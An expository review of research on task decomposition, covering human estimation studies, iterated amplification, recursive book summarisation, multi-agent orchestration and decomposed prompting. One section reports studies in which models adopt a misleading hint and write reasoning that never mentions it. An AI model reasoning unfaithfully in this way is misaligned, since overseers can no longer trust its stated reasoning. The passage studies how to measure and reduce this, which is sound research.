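Cheng and colleagues chose tasks with an obvious way to split them, and the program enforced that split. They warned that many complex tasks have no obvious split, and that splitting may not help with a task as small as sorting three lines, because a person can hold them in memory.

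### When splitting an estimate helps

Forecasting researchers have studied a harder case, in which someone has to estimate an unknown number. She estimates several factors and multiplies them, much as the workers did for the dimes in the bathtub, instead of guessing the number directly. The researchers call this judgmental decomposition.

Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, gave 151 students up to five questions, such as how many packs of Polaroid colour film Americans used in 1970. About half the students guessed directly. The others estimated quantities such as the population, the average family size and the share of families with a camera. To score an answer, the researchers divided the larger of the estimate and the true value by the smaller, so a score of 5 means the estimate was five times too high or too low.

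Splitting did significantly better in nine of 13 comparisons and worse in only one, where the median scores were 6.0 and 5.9. The gains were largest on the questions students found hardest. When students estimated how many pounds of tobacco were produced in 1969, 64% of the direct guesses were off by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of the split ones.

These results made splitting look like a safe habit, but simple arithmetic shows why it can't always help. Errors in a product are easiest to handle as logarithms. A log error of 0.5 means that an estimate is typically off by a factor of about 1.65. If three factors each have a log error of 0.5 and the errors are independent, the log error of their product is

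√(0.5² + 0.5² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.87,

which is a factor of about 2.4. This beats a direct guess with a log error of 1.2, a factor of about 3.3. It loses to a direct guess with a log error of 0.6, a factor of about 1.8, even though each part is easier to estimate than the whole.

MacGregor's later review, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, recommends splitting only when people can estimate the parts more accurately or more confidently than the target. By this arithmetic, that rule isn't quite strict enough. With three equally uncertain factors, splitting improves the estimate only if each factor's log error is below about 58% of the direct guess's. If the direct guess has a log error of 0.6, for example, each factor's must be below about 0.35.

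The errors may not be independent either, especially when one person estimates every part. Someone who tends to guess low may guess low three times. If the correlation between each pair of errors is 0.5, the combined error rises from 0.87 to 1.22, and splitting no longer beats even the poor direct guess. Separate estimators might do better, since they don't necessarily share habits. Looking up a factor also helps. If one of the three is known exactly and the errors in the other two are independent, the combined error is 0.71.

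MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, suspected that splitting helps mainly with very large numbers that people are unsure about. They tested this on 280 people with ten questions. The table shows the average (geometric mean) factor by which people were wrong. All quantities are for the United States unless noted.

| Quantity | Correct answer | Direct guess | Split estimate |
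|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, in inches | 3.71 | 1.82 | 1.41 |
| Number of presidents | 41 | 1.23 | 1.35 |
| Immigrants from Argentina per year | 2,800 | 4.89 | 46.77 |
| Bank failures in 1993 | 4,004 | 10.45 | 19.50 |
| Area in square miles | 3,540,940 | 33.88 | 1.70 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16,900,000 | 7.76 | 10.96 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23,400,000 | 19.95 | 15.85 |
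| Car accidents per year | 24,100,000 | 93.33 | 1.86 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124,000,000 | 17.38 | 10.00 |
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide per year | 4,243,000,000 | 45.71 | 6.92 |

Splitting the questions improved estimates for five of the six large numbers and worsened them for three of the four small ones. MacGregor and Armstrong describe the median gain on the large numbers as roughly 20-fold, but they got this figure by subtracting one error factor from the other. Dividing them better shows how much closer people came, and by that measure the two middle questions improved by factors of 1.7 and 6.6. After looking at earlier studies, MacGregor and Armstrong also lowered the cutoff for a large number from eight digits to seven. The area question, which showed one of the biggest gains, counts as large only under the new cutoff.

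The question about car accidents shows how splitting can correct a mistake that most people share. The answer was 24.1 million, but three-quarters of the direct guesses were below about 1.5 million. The split estimates varied more from person to person but were much closer to the truth on average. People seem to have no feel for numbers this large. A misprint in the 1975 paper turned the 66.5 million postcards sent to a radio contest into 66.5 billion, and other papers repeated the figure without question.

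For the question about Argentine immigrants, the parts were no easier to estimate than the whole. People's estimates of each part varied about as much as their direct guesses, so multiplying them increased the spread. The middle half of the direct guesses covered a factor of ten, compared with nearly 140 for the estimates built from parts. One part was the population of the United States, which MacGregor and Armstrong had expected people to know, but the median estimate was off by a factor of about two. In practice anyone would look that up, as Ought's workers could with their computers.

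Other experiments were less favourable. Henrion, Fischer and Mullin (1993), in *Divide and conquer?*, asked people for ranges as well as best guesses, and found that splitting had no significant effect on the accuracy of either. However, direct guesses tended to be too low, while guesses made by splitting tended to be too high. When people guessed directly, the true value often exceeded the figure they had been 99% certain was high enough. According to MacGregor and Armstrong, Henrion's subjects had even been given the correct population and reported that the parts were easier to estimate than the whole, so easier sub-questions don't guarantee a better answer.

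### Splitting a probability

Forecasters often divide up a probability in a similar way. They list the steps that must all happen, estimate a probability for each step given the earlier ones, and multiply. Small errors in the same direction compound quickly. If an event needs six steps and each really has a 90% chance, the event has a 53% chance. Someone who estimates 80% for every step gets 26%.

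*There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reviewed tests of this method and found the evidence weak. The favourable studies it quotes mostly concern sales figures and other time series, where people estimated the trend and the seasonal pattern separately. It also cites critics who think that multiplying probabilities consistently makes events look too unlikely. The author changed the post's title after a reader pointed out that the evidence against the method was just as weak. The post suggested an experiment in which four forecasters would make 70 forecasts in under six hours, splitting some questions into parts and answering others directly.

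A different way of splitting probabilities did better. In *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities*, business students answered 32 general knowledge questions, in some cases by considering a related event first. Suppose a student thinks there is a 70% chance that the related event happened, and that the answer is 60% likely to be right if it did and 20% likely if it didn't. Her overall probability is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 48%. These split judgements were more accurate than direct ones, and more consistent when the students answered the questions again. This may be because the calculation takes a weighted average of two judgements, so their errors can partly cancel, whereas multiplying a long series of probabilities involves no averaging.

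### How people choose the parts

In most of these experiments, the researchers divided the work. Armstrong and colleagues had 11 students break two questions into parts themselves and gave 11 others ready-made parts. The students who made their own parts did worse on both questions, but the differences weren't significant. Henrion and colleagues found no difference in accuracy between the two approaches.

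*Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* (Correa, Ho and colleagues, 2023) examines how people find a way to split a task. In its example, a person wants to walk from work to the post office, a route she rarely takes. She could plan the shortest way, but it may be easier to head for a café she knows and continue from there. The walk may be a little longer, but she has less to work out.

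In their model, each stage of a trip is scored by adding the number of steps walked to the time spent planning it, and the person chooses the stops that keep the total low. Suppose the direct route takes 10 steps and 30 units of planning, for a total of 40. If the route through the café takes 12 steps but only 10 units of planning, its total is 22, so she does better to go that way. The model also has her use the same set of stops for all the trips she might make in that area, so a good stop has to be useful on many of them. The best set depends on how she searches for a route, because a stop that saves a lot of effort under one method may save little under another.

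Correa and colleagues tested the model on 806 people with 30 networks of connected places. The model fitted people's choices better than rival theories of how an ideal planner would divide the task. A simple rule of choosing places that lie on many of the shortest routes between other places fitted even better. The model explains why this rule works well, since such places are useful on many trips.

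This is encouraging for factored cognition because it suggests that people can choose sensible stages, at least when they have a map. Nobody has a map of a hard research question, and finding where to divide it may be most of the work, as Harth argued. People in the model also choose stages partly to save themselves effort, but the parts of an estimate that come to mind most easily may not have the smallest errors.

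### Tests from 2025 and 2026

*Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds*, a March 2026 preprint by Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano Charreau and colleagues, tested estimation by groups of four who discussed questions in an online chat. In one experiment, the researchers told 30 groups to break each problem into parts and make rough estimates, and another 30 to share their first guesses and combine them. The groups that split the problems made smaller errors, but the difference was modest (about a quarter of a standard deviation, p = 0.04).

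One discussion from an earlier experiment, in which groups chose their own approach, shows how this works and how it can go wrong. The group had to estimate the number of steps inside the Obelisk in Buenos Aires. They compared it to a 20-storey building with ten steps per floor, which makes 200. One member thought 15 steps per floor was more realistic, which makes 300. Another felt 300 was too many, so they settled on 250. The correct answer is 206. A second group, which mostly traded guesses, also settled on 250.

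A third experiment compared 20 groups with 80 people working alone, all of whom had instructions to split the problems. The solo workers improved on their first guesses by 0.28 standard deviations, and group members by 0.69. Nobody worked alone without the instructions, so some of the solo gain may come from spending longer on the question. Each group also shared one conversation, so members could object to a number or to the way someone else had divided the problem, which Mosaic's isolated workers could not do.

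Other recent studies have an AI system divide the question for a person. In *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (He, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025), 233 people checked factual claims with AI advice. One claim was that a trade agreement is a treaty, that its purpose was to extend the trading system to services, and that every member of the World Trade Organization has joined it. Some participants judged the whole claim, while others first checked each of its three parts against documents.

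Checking the parts didn't improve results overall. It helped when the AI's advice was misleading, because people who paid attention to the steps could see where the advice went wrong. But it also made people less willing to follow the AI, which could lead them to reject good advice. He and colleagues then asked people to consider how useful each document was, hoping to make them more careful. Results got worse, probably because of too much extra mental work.

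*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) cites factored cognition as a forerunner. The experiment used 191 questions about which OpenAI's GPT-5-mini was especially unsure. The model divided each question into subtasks, answered them and gave its confidence in each answer. People saw the full list with the model's answers, and had to supply their own wherever its confidence was below 80%. The model then combined everything into a final answer.

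People who divided up their work were more accurate than people who had no help, by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts, 18 on very difficult academic questions and 10 on factual questions that require a search. Each gain was measured on at most 30 questions. The people who divided up their work also saw the model's suggestions, so dividing the work alone may not account for the improvement.

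The gain was zero on three sets of questions about detecting deception. Xu and colleagues suspect that the model created subtasks about the subject of a conversation rather than about whether one of the speakers was being deceptive. People could answer all those subtasks correctly and still have no better idea of who was lying.

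## Experiments that trained models through small questions

Experiments on people can test only part of iterated amplification, because the method also trains a model on the answers that the divided work is supposed to produce. Christiano and colleagues tested the learning part in 2018, using a short program instead of a person as the expert that split each question. The questions were puzzles that a computer can solve, so the model's answers were easy to check.

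### Repeating a shuffle

In one of the five tasks, the model receives a rule for shuffling 64 items, such as cards, and must find where one of them ends up after several repetitions. Suppose the question is where the card in position 3 ends up after 13 repetitions. The example below uses made-up positions but splits the question the way the program did.

1. The program asks the current model where a card in position 3 goes after six repetitions. The model answers position 40.
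2. The program asks where a card in position 40 goes after six repetitions. The model answers position 17.
3. The program looks up where one shuffle sends a card in position 17. It finds position 52 and gives that as the answer to the whole question.
4. A helper model learns from the records of many such sessions until it can do the program's job, and then produces a large supply of answered questions.
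5. The main model trains on those answers, so that it learns to get from position 3 and 13 repetitions to position 52 in one go.

Only the lookup in the third step is certain to be correct, so at first the program gets reliable answers only for two or three repetitions, where lookups are enough. Once the model has learned those, sessions on four to seven repetitions start to produce correct answers, then sessions on eight to 15, and so on up to 63.

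If the model answers questions about six repetitions correctly 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, the combined answer for 13 is right about 90% of the time. The model then imitates that answer with slight errors. During training, Christiano and colleagues found that the model was always a little less accurate than the combined system it was learning from.

| Task | Question | How the program splits it | Queries to the program |
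|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where is a card after 13 repetitions of a shuffle? | Ask about six repetitions, then six more, then look up one | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of *x*, given a list of definitions such as *x* = *f*(*y*, *z*)? | Ask for *y* and *z*, then look up *f* | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do a function's values add up to over all strings that match 0\*\*1\*\*? | Put 0 in place of the first star, then 1, and add the two totals | 10,000 |
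| Union find | Which label belongs to the group of connected points that contains *x*? | Ask for a point on the way to the labelled one, then ask for that point's label | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How many steps is it from *x* to *y* in a network? | Ask for the first stop on the way, then the distance from there | 24,000 |

To find the first stop on the shortest path from *x* to *y*, the program asks the model that same question. It gets a second suggestion by either asking again or picking a random neighbour of *x*, and if both are possible first stops, it keeps the one that seems closer to *y*. A tree of people following this rule would never finish, because each worker would pass the same question on to the next. The rule works in training because the model always returns some answer, and the comparison tends to improve it.

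Christiano and colleagues compared amplification with ordinary supervised learning, in which the model trains on correct answers. Amplification learned all five tasks, at worst modestly more slowly. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 queries to the program that served as the expert, while supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers. Amplification took slightly more training steps and about twice as much computation per question, but the system generated most of the examples itself. Needing so few answers from the expert would matter a great deal if the expert were a person.

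The trained model also went beyond the program by learning to answer without building the full tree of smaller questions. For 63 repetitions, working through that tree with the program's rule takes 63 lookups, the same number as following the shuffle one repetition at a time.

These results show that the training loop can be stable even when nobody tells the model the right answers to the large questions. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that the results don't show that people can supply the splits. They had also chosen the training questions so that every sub-question would come up reasonably often, which is much harder to arrange for questions about the real world.

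Their example of a realistic task is choosing between two designs for a city's public transport. Feedback on the real result would take ten years. A person could ask the model to compare the designs' usefulness and cost and to look for risks, and could split each of these tasks further. But to combine the answers, she has to weigh a lower cost against serving more people. The model is supposed to learn such value judgements from her, but no program in the experiment had to make any. In OpenAI's announcement of the work, Christiano and Amodei said that later versions would probably include feedback from actual humans.

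### Summaries of summaries

OpenAI did involve people in a later project, on novels. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained versions of the language model GPT-3 to summarise whole books. OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021) presented this as a test of ways to supervise AI when its output is hard or slow for people to evaluate. Judging a summary of a novel normally requires reading the novel first.

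A program cut each book into passages of about 600 tokens, or roughly 450 words, at chapter or paragraph breaks where possible. A book had about 200 passages on average. The model summarised each passage, and the program joined the summaries in groups of 10 to 13. The model then summarised each group, which left about 20 longer summaries. Usually, two more rounds of joining and summarising produced a single summary of the whole book. Each round was meant to make the text five to ten times shorter.

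The same model wrote the summaries at every level, and neither it nor the labellers chose where to split the text. Along with each passage, the model saw as many of the preceding summaries from the same level as fit in its 2,048-token input, so the passages were not completely isolated. Wu and colleagues found in early tests that including these summaries helped.

Labellers first wrote summaries for the model to imitate. Then they compared pairs of the model's summaries and chose the better one, considering whether it covered the important points, was accurate and made sense for its length. A second model, the reward model, learned to predict these choices. Wu and colleagues then trained the summarising model with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward, using the reward model's scores as the reward. Each summary earned its own reward, so a good summary of the whole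 book did not increase the reward for the summaries it was built from.

Labellers judged a summary only against the text the model had received. At the lowest level, this was a passage from the book, but higher up it was a series of other summaries. If one of those summaries was wrong, a higher one that repeated the mistake still counted as accurate. Wu and colleagues would have preferred labellers to judge each summary against the book itself, with the lower summaries as an aid, but this would have complicated the work and the models couldn't take in enough text.

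### What the labellers saved and what the books lost

Labellers took more than 12 hours on average to read a book and over an hour more to summarise it, more than 50 times as long as one of the small tasks. For a passage at the lowest level, they spent about two and a half minutes reading and four minutes writing. When they compared several summaries of the same passage, each comparison took 1.8 minutes, including reading. Wu and colleagues estimated that the time needed for 100,000 small labels would have produced summaries of at most 2,000 whole books. Small tasks save time per label, but a label about one passage gives the model less to learn from than a summary of an entire book.

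Wu and colleagues tested their models on the 40 most popular books of 2020 on the website Goodreads, which were too recent to be in the training data. Two labellers read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the models' summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. The best model got a 6 for just over 5% of its summaries and a 5 for just over 15%. Some human summaries got the same scores, but the human average was much higher.

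Scores for whole books were also well below scores for the separate small tasks. Wu and colleagues attributed this to errors that accumulate from level to level. The labelling method made those errors hard to correct, because a labeller working on a higher-level summary couldn't see that a lower-level one was wrong.

The whole-book summaries often read like a list of events. Labellers complained most about the model confusing characters and attributing one character's actions to another. It also missed what a book was about. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned that he became president. In *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand, and the chapter makes clear that he means for a dance. The model was given only the passage and wrote that he had asked for her hand in marriage. The judges in Ought's film-review experiment made the same kind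 of mistake when they read "kids" and "brats" without the rest of the review.

A clue in a mystery novel may seem unimportant until the last chapter, and a growing resentment between two people may consist of details too small for any chapter summary to include. More training on the upper levels can't restore details left out of the lower-level summaries. This seems to have been less of a problem for non-fiction, which made up only six of the 40 test books but five of the seven with the highest-rated model summaries.

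Wu and colleagues also ran a small test in which every step included a question about the book. The model had to answer it from the text it was given, or else summarise whatever was relevant. They judged that 29 of 100 questions could be answered correctly from the final texts, compared with ten from ordinary summaries. The evidence is informal because they did the judging themselves, but it suggests that self-contained subtasks lose a lot of useful information when workers don't know what the answer is for. The drawback is that the whole tree has to run again for every question.

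GPT-3 drew on its earlier training as well as the text it was given. When Wu and colleagues replaced many of the names in a Harry Potter book, the model still turned "you-know-who" into Voldemort, a name that no longer appeared in the text. With a prequel to *The Hunger Games*, it added characters from the original trilogy who weren't in the new book. The calls in a tree of model calls are therefore less isolated than they look, because limiting what a model sees doesn't limit what it remembers.

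One result is awkward for iterated amplification, which relies on the upper levels of the tree to produce better training data. Models trained only on the first group of passages in each book and the summary that combines them did about as well on whole books as models trained on the entire tree. The last large model trained on the entire tree was noticeably worse than the one before it. Wu and colleagues suggested several causes, including poor input for the higher tasks, since labellers agreed with each other less when the summaries they worked from were less coherent. They also couldn't rule out a bug. It's encouraging that the skill carried over to levels where the model had no training, but this was easier than it would be with varied sub-questions because every task in the tree was a summary.

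Wu and colleagues described their method as a version of iterated amplification with a fixed way of splitting the task. They kept using the tree of summaries instead of training a single model to read a book and summarize it directly, so a reader could often trace a fact back to the original passage.

A model can learn a large task through small ones when somebody already knows how to divide it. In 2018 the method for dividing the task was written into the expert program, and in 2021 it was written into the program that cut up the books. Neither experiment tested whether people can find good ways to divide an unfamiliar problem, or whether a model can learn to do this from them.

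### Rewards for the final answer

Researchers kept looking for ways to supervise tasks that people can't judge directly, but few had people divide the tasks. According to *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (2025), human decomposition is hard to scale to complex tasks. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) still lists iterated amplification among proposed methods, but the earlier experiments it compares itself with are all about debate.

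*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, uses the term "amplified oversight" for help given to a human judge. In its example, two copies of a model look for flaws in each other's output and explain them to the judge. Amplified oversight has the same aim as Christiano's scheme, but it doesn't require anyone to break the task into small questions.

Meanwhile, developers found that they could train models to reason by rewarding correct final answers. A reasoning model writes out a long train of thought before it replies. When the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 was trained, an automatic verifier checked its solutions, and reinforcement learning made the kind of reasoning that led to correct ones more likely, without anyone having to show the model how to divide a problem. *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* notes that the model learned to plan and to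 correct itself this way with only a modest amount of training data.

This is close to the outcome supervision that Ought warned about. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes a similar approach. For reasoning problems and other tasks with checkable solutions, fixed rules determine whether the result earns a reward. For open-ended work, other models grade the output on qualities such as helpfulness and relevance. People help produce some of the examples that the model imitates before reinforcement learning begins.

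### Models that learn to delegate

Kimi K2.5 also learns to split up tasks. A main model, the orchestrator, decides when to create subagents and what to ask of them. The subagents work in parallel and have no predefined roles. According to Kimi's announcement, the system can use up to 100 subagents and 1,500 coordinated steps. This training changes only the orchestrator, while the subagents run on fixed, earlier saved versions of the model.

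The report explains that it is hard to know whom to credit for a result. A correct final answer doesn't mean that every subagent did its job, and a wrong one doesn't mean that they all failed. Keeping the subagents fixed avoids having to decide. The orchestrator's reward is

λ₁ · *r*_parallel + λ₂ · *r*_finish + *r*_perf,

where *r*_perf depends on how well the whole task turned out. The other two terms correct bad habits early in training. Without *r*_parallel, which rewards creating subagents, the orchestrator tends to do everything alone. But with only that reward, it could create crowds of subagents for no good reason, so *r*_finish rewards subtasks that get finished. Both weights, λ₁ and λ₂, fall to zero as training continues, which leaves only the result.

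The training also limits how long the work may take. Suppose the orchestrator uses one step to start three subagents, which need 10, 12 and 30 steps. This counts as 31 steps, because the subagents run at the same time and the slowest takes 30. If the orchestrator divides the same 52 steps of work into parts of 18, 17 and 17, the total is 19. The limit therefore encourages equally long parts, whether or not those parts would make sense to a person. No term in the reward depends on a person checking a subtask.

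On WideSearch, a test of collecting many facts from the web, the swarm scored 79.0% to a single agent's 72.7% and was up to 4.5 times as fast. On BrowseComp, which asks for information that is hard to find, it scored 78.4% to the single agent's 60.6%. But a single agent that discarded context along the way scored 74.9%, so most of the gain on BrowseComp may come from keeping the model's working text short rather than from dividing the work well.

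Other projects train a model to call on copies of itself, which is closer to amplification. In *Recursive Language Models* (2025), a large model produced records of how it divided up long texts, and a much smaller model trained on a filtered selection of them. A language model can already handle the requests at the bottom of the tree, so the small model mainly had to learn the top worker's job. It learned to build the tree, whereas the 2018 model learned only the answers. The small model improved substantially, but the paper calls the project a small-scale exercise and says much larger ones are needed.

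*Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a single model to fill every position in the tree. The model has to learn when to delegate, how to describe a subtask to a copy of itself and how to combine the replies. In three kinds of task, the model succeeded more often by delegating than by working alone, and it could handle harder problems and jobs far too long for its context window. However, each kind of task had its own training run, so it is still unknown whether a model can learn to divide problems in general, as the factored cognition hypothesis would require.

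With reinforcement learning, a model can find its own ways to split a task. The helper model in 2018 only learned to copy the expert program's splits, and the program that divided the books in 2021 followed a fixed rule. However, the newer models learn to split tasks using results that can be checked, while iterated amplification was meant for tasks where no such check exists.

The same gap appears inside the tree, because subtasks that a model invents have no answer key. In *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026) have the model write a rubric, or list of criteria, for each subtask and then score its own work. They use an outside judge only to train the model to write rubrics. Training the model on its own scores worked better than using the judge's scores directly, and learning to judge subtasks also made the model better at solving them.

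A person could read such a rubric and object to it, although the method doesn't require anyone to. Lyu and colleagues use the same model to do the work and to grade it, so it may overlook the same mistake twice. The mistake can still show up in the final result if the task is checkable, but for the two transport designs that could take ten years.

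## Experiments that split a task among calls to a language model

Ought had trouble keeping people isolated from each other, but calls to a language model are isolated by default. In each call, the model has access only to the text passed to it and has no memory of earlier calls. Researchers can therefore divide a task among many calls to an existing model and compare the result with what the same model produces in a single call.

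### How reliable each step has to be

Suppose a model gets each step right 99.9% of the time, and a single wrong step ruins the result. If the errors are independent, a task of *n* steps succeeds with probability 0.999^*n*. That is 99% for ten steps, 37% for a thousand, and practically zero for a million.

Repeating each step and taking the majority answer makes errors much rarer. With three tries per step, the majority is wrong only if at least two tries are wrong, which happens about three times in a million. A task of a thousand steps then succeeds about 99.7% of the time. A task of a million steps succeeds only about 5% of the time, though five tries per step would raise this to about 99%.

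Taking a majority vote among repeated attempts works best when the steps are small, because a program can easily check whether two short answers match. Three attempts at a whole report will differ in nearly every sentence, so no version will have a majority.

The calculation does not hold if the errors are not independent. Suppose that on one of the million steps, the model gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time. A majority of three is then wrong on that step about 65% of the time, and a majority of nine about 73%. More votes make failure more likely, and the whole task usually fails even if the other 999,999 steps are perfect. A developer who tests 10,000 steps chosen at random has a 1% chance of testing the bad one.

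Voting works only when the correct answer is also the most common one, as Yang, Guo and colleagues point out in *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (2025), a survey of ways to get better answers by using more computation. They also discuss how an early mistake leads to errors in later steps. One remedy is to have the model check individual facts in a draft by asking a separate question about each, so that the draft's errors influence the check less. Another is to use outside evidence, such as a search result or a program's output.

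Many real tasks can tolerate a few errors. A summary of a novel can still be useful if it gets a minor character's name wrong, but one false step may make a proof worthless.

### Early tests with GPT-3

EleutherAI, an open research group, tried factored cognition on GPT-3 in 2021, using arithmetic because the model was bad at it. One task was to evaluate expressions such as (9 + (1 − 3) × 7) × 6. When the model had to answer immediately, it got 15.4% of the simplest expressions right. When the prompt contained examples that simplified an expression one operation at a time, it got 66.4% right. For expressions with two more levels of nesting, the examples raised accuracy from 1.6% to 17.2%.

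The extra text gave the model more computation as well as a method, so EleutherAI also tried padding the immediate-answer prompts with blank spaces, which didn't help. But the model did all the steps within one call, which is closer to showing its working than to factored cognition.

Another of EleutherAI's tasks did use separate calls. The model had to evaluate functions defined in terms of other functions, so one call listed the values needed, other calls worked them out, and another combined them. At the lowest level of difficulty, this raised accuracy from 2.8% for direct answers to 22.0%. Two levels up, it raised accuracy only from 0% to 0.9%.

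On multiple-choice word problems, GPT-3 scored between 20.8% and 22.5%, compared with 20% for guessing. EleutherAI suspected that the data was too noisy and that the worked examples left out the hardest part, turning the words into a calculation.

Khot, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Decomposed Prompting*, gave each kind of subtask its own prompt. One prompt taught the model to list the subtasks, and a program sent each subtask to a prompt with examples of that kind, or to ordinary software such as a search engine. In one test, the model had to take the letter at a given position from every word in a name and join the letters. GPT-3 often picked the wrong letter, so the researchers split that step again: one call numbered the letters of the word, and another found the letter with the right number.

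The researchers also wrote out the same procedure as a single chain of reasoning for the model to follow in one call. The separate calls did better, so the gain did not come only from a better procedure. On two sets of mathematics problems, however, adding a step that corrected the format of the answers improved results by 14 to 17 percentage points, and that step has little to do with dividing the problem.

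Nobody needs a language model to join letters. In a 2023 discussion among people interested in AI safety, one participant complained that, except for very contrived tasks, they knew of none where delegating sub-problems to separate processes worked better than writing a good prompt. Another participant cited Voyager, a program that plays Minecraft by having a language model write code. Its developers had removed parts of the system around the model one at a time and found that these parts mattered. The first participant accepted the example but suspected that a large AI company would get further by training a model on the game directly.

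### Finding the step that went wrong

In *Iterated Decomposition* (2023), Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues report on tasks that people actually needed done. They worked on Elicit at Ought and wanted it to answer questions about medical trials for researchers reviewing the literature.

The developers start with a simple way of splitting the task and run it on papers where they already know the correct answers. When an answer is wrong, they look through a record of all the model calls to find where the error began. They repair that step, for example by splitting it further or giving it more text, and try again. A single answer can involve hundreds or thousands of calls, so Ought built a viewer called ICE for these records.

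One question was whether a trial had used a placebo. In the version of Elicit then in use, one model ranked the paper's paragraphs by relevance, and another, a version of GPT-3, answered from the top paragraph alone. This gave the right answer for 71% of 48 test papers. The 14 papers it got wrong all described a placebo, but in each case the first model had chosen a paragraph other than the one that described it most clearly. In ten of them, the chosen paragraph contained no sign of a placebo.

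Reppert and colleagues replaced this with two lines of questioning. In the first, they asked the model to identify the groups of participants in the trial and say whether any had received a placebo. In the second, they asked whether each paragraph gave evidence of a placebo, then combined the answers. Accuracy rose to 98%.

The record showed that nearly all the improvement came from questioning every paragraph. The questions about groups ended with a check on whether participants could tell which treatment they were getting. Whenever the earlier steps had found a likely placebo, the answer to this check was that participants might be able to tell, and the result was "unclear". The final accuracy alone would not have revealed that half of the design contributed almost nothing.

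A short program that looked for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" scored 94%, only two papers fewer than the new method. The program was much worse at describing what the placebo was. It succeeded on 10% of 20 papers, compared with 25% for the old version of Elicit and 65% for the new method.

The other tasks had no such shortcut, because papers describe the same thing in many ways. Reppert and colleagues asked which experiments each paper reported, which groups each experiment had, and how well each group had kept to its treatment. They also tried their best method on questions about language-processing research, though they had not designed it for such questions.

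| Task | Test items | Elicit's earlier method | With better choice of paragraphs | Also with examples of expert answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the experiments | 50 | 40% | 55% | 70% |
| Name the groups in each experiment | 50 | 55% | 78% | 86% |
| Say how well each group kept to its treatment | 135 | 53% | 61% | 70% |
| Answer questions about language-processing papers | 100 | 38% | 55% | 69% |

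To choose better paragraphs, the program showed the model one paragraph at a time and measured the probability the model assigned to the statement that the paragraph did not mention the answer. The lower this probability, the more likely the paragraph was to contain the answer. For the question about keeping to treatment, the share of relevant paragraphs that the program found rose from 9% to 76%.

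Part of the improvement in the last column came from showing the model what a good answer looks like, which would also help a system that didn't split the task. Adding steps did not always help. A step in which the model reread the chosen paragraphs together and discarded the unnecessary ones improved the naming of experiments from 55% to 60%, but lowered accuracy on keeping to treatment from 61% to 54%.

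Fixing one step also does not remove the limits of the next. Even when Reppert and colleagues supplied the right paragraphs, the original answering step was right about adherence to treatment only 77% of the time. They cite an experiment by Ofir Press and others (2022) in which a model failed about 40% of the questions for which it could answer every sub-question. It failed less often when it wrote out and answered the sub-questions first.

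These results are good evidence that developers can find and fix errors when a system works in visible steps. They are weaker evidence that people can supervise AI this way on questions where nobody knows the answer, because the developers needed correct answers to notice errors. The developers also designed the splits. Reppert and colleagues expected language models to eventually split the tasks and find the errors instead.

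### Whether the visible steps determine the answer

Reading a model's steps is useful only if the answer depends on them. Many models answer better when they first write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, but this reasoning may not be what caused the answer. For example, if a user hints at a wrong answer, the model may adopt it and write an argument that never mentions the hint.

In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, who worked mainly at the AI company Anthropic, tested whether isolated sub-questions reduce this problem. They gave 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four collections to a model with the same base as Claude 1.3. One question asked whether the bands LostAlone and Guster had the same number of members.

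In the factored method, the model first lists sub-questions, some of which may need the answers to others. Separate calls answer those that don't depend on unanswered sub-questions, without seeing the original question. The model then fills these answers into the remaining sub-questions, and the process repeats until the model has enough information. A final call receives the original question with all the sub-questions and their answers, and chooses an answer.

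Radhakrishnan and colleagues compared this with an ordinary chain of thought and with an intermediate method, in which the model writes and answers sub-questions within a single call. They measured faithfulness in three ways. They cut the reasoning short to see how much the answer depended on the missing part, put mistakes into the reasoning to see how often the answer changed, and added misleading hints to the question to see how far accuracy fell.

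| Measure | Answer only, after examples | Chain of thought | Sub-questions in one call | Sub-questions in separate calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 79.7% | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Dependence on the full reasoning (higher is better) | – | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Sensitivity to inserted mistakes (higher is better) | – | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| Change in accuracy with misleading hints, in percentage points | −10.5 | −11.3 | −16.0 | −3.6 |

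The intermediate method, writing sub-questions in a single call, was enough to make the answer much more sensitive to inserted mistakes. But misleading hints lowered its accuracy even more than they did with an ordinary chain of thought. Only separate calls helped against the hints, which makes sense because a call can't be influenced by a hint that isn't in its prompt.

The factored method lowered accuracy by 4.2 percentage points, or about 50 more wrong answers out of 1,200. On elementary science questions, which often have no natural parts, it got 85.7%, compared with 88.0% when the model answered immediately after some examples. Radhakrishnan and colleagues also had to revise their examples because the model sometimes wrote sub-questions that nobody could answer without the original question. The same problem made hand-overs difficult for Ought's participants.

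Even with separate calls, the reasoning may not fully explain how the model reached its answer. The call that lists the sub-questions and the call that gives the final answer both include the original question, so a hint in it can influence what the model asks and how it uses the replies. But someone checking the work can trust that the sub-answers weren't written to fit the hint, unless a sub-question included it.

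### A million moves without a mistake

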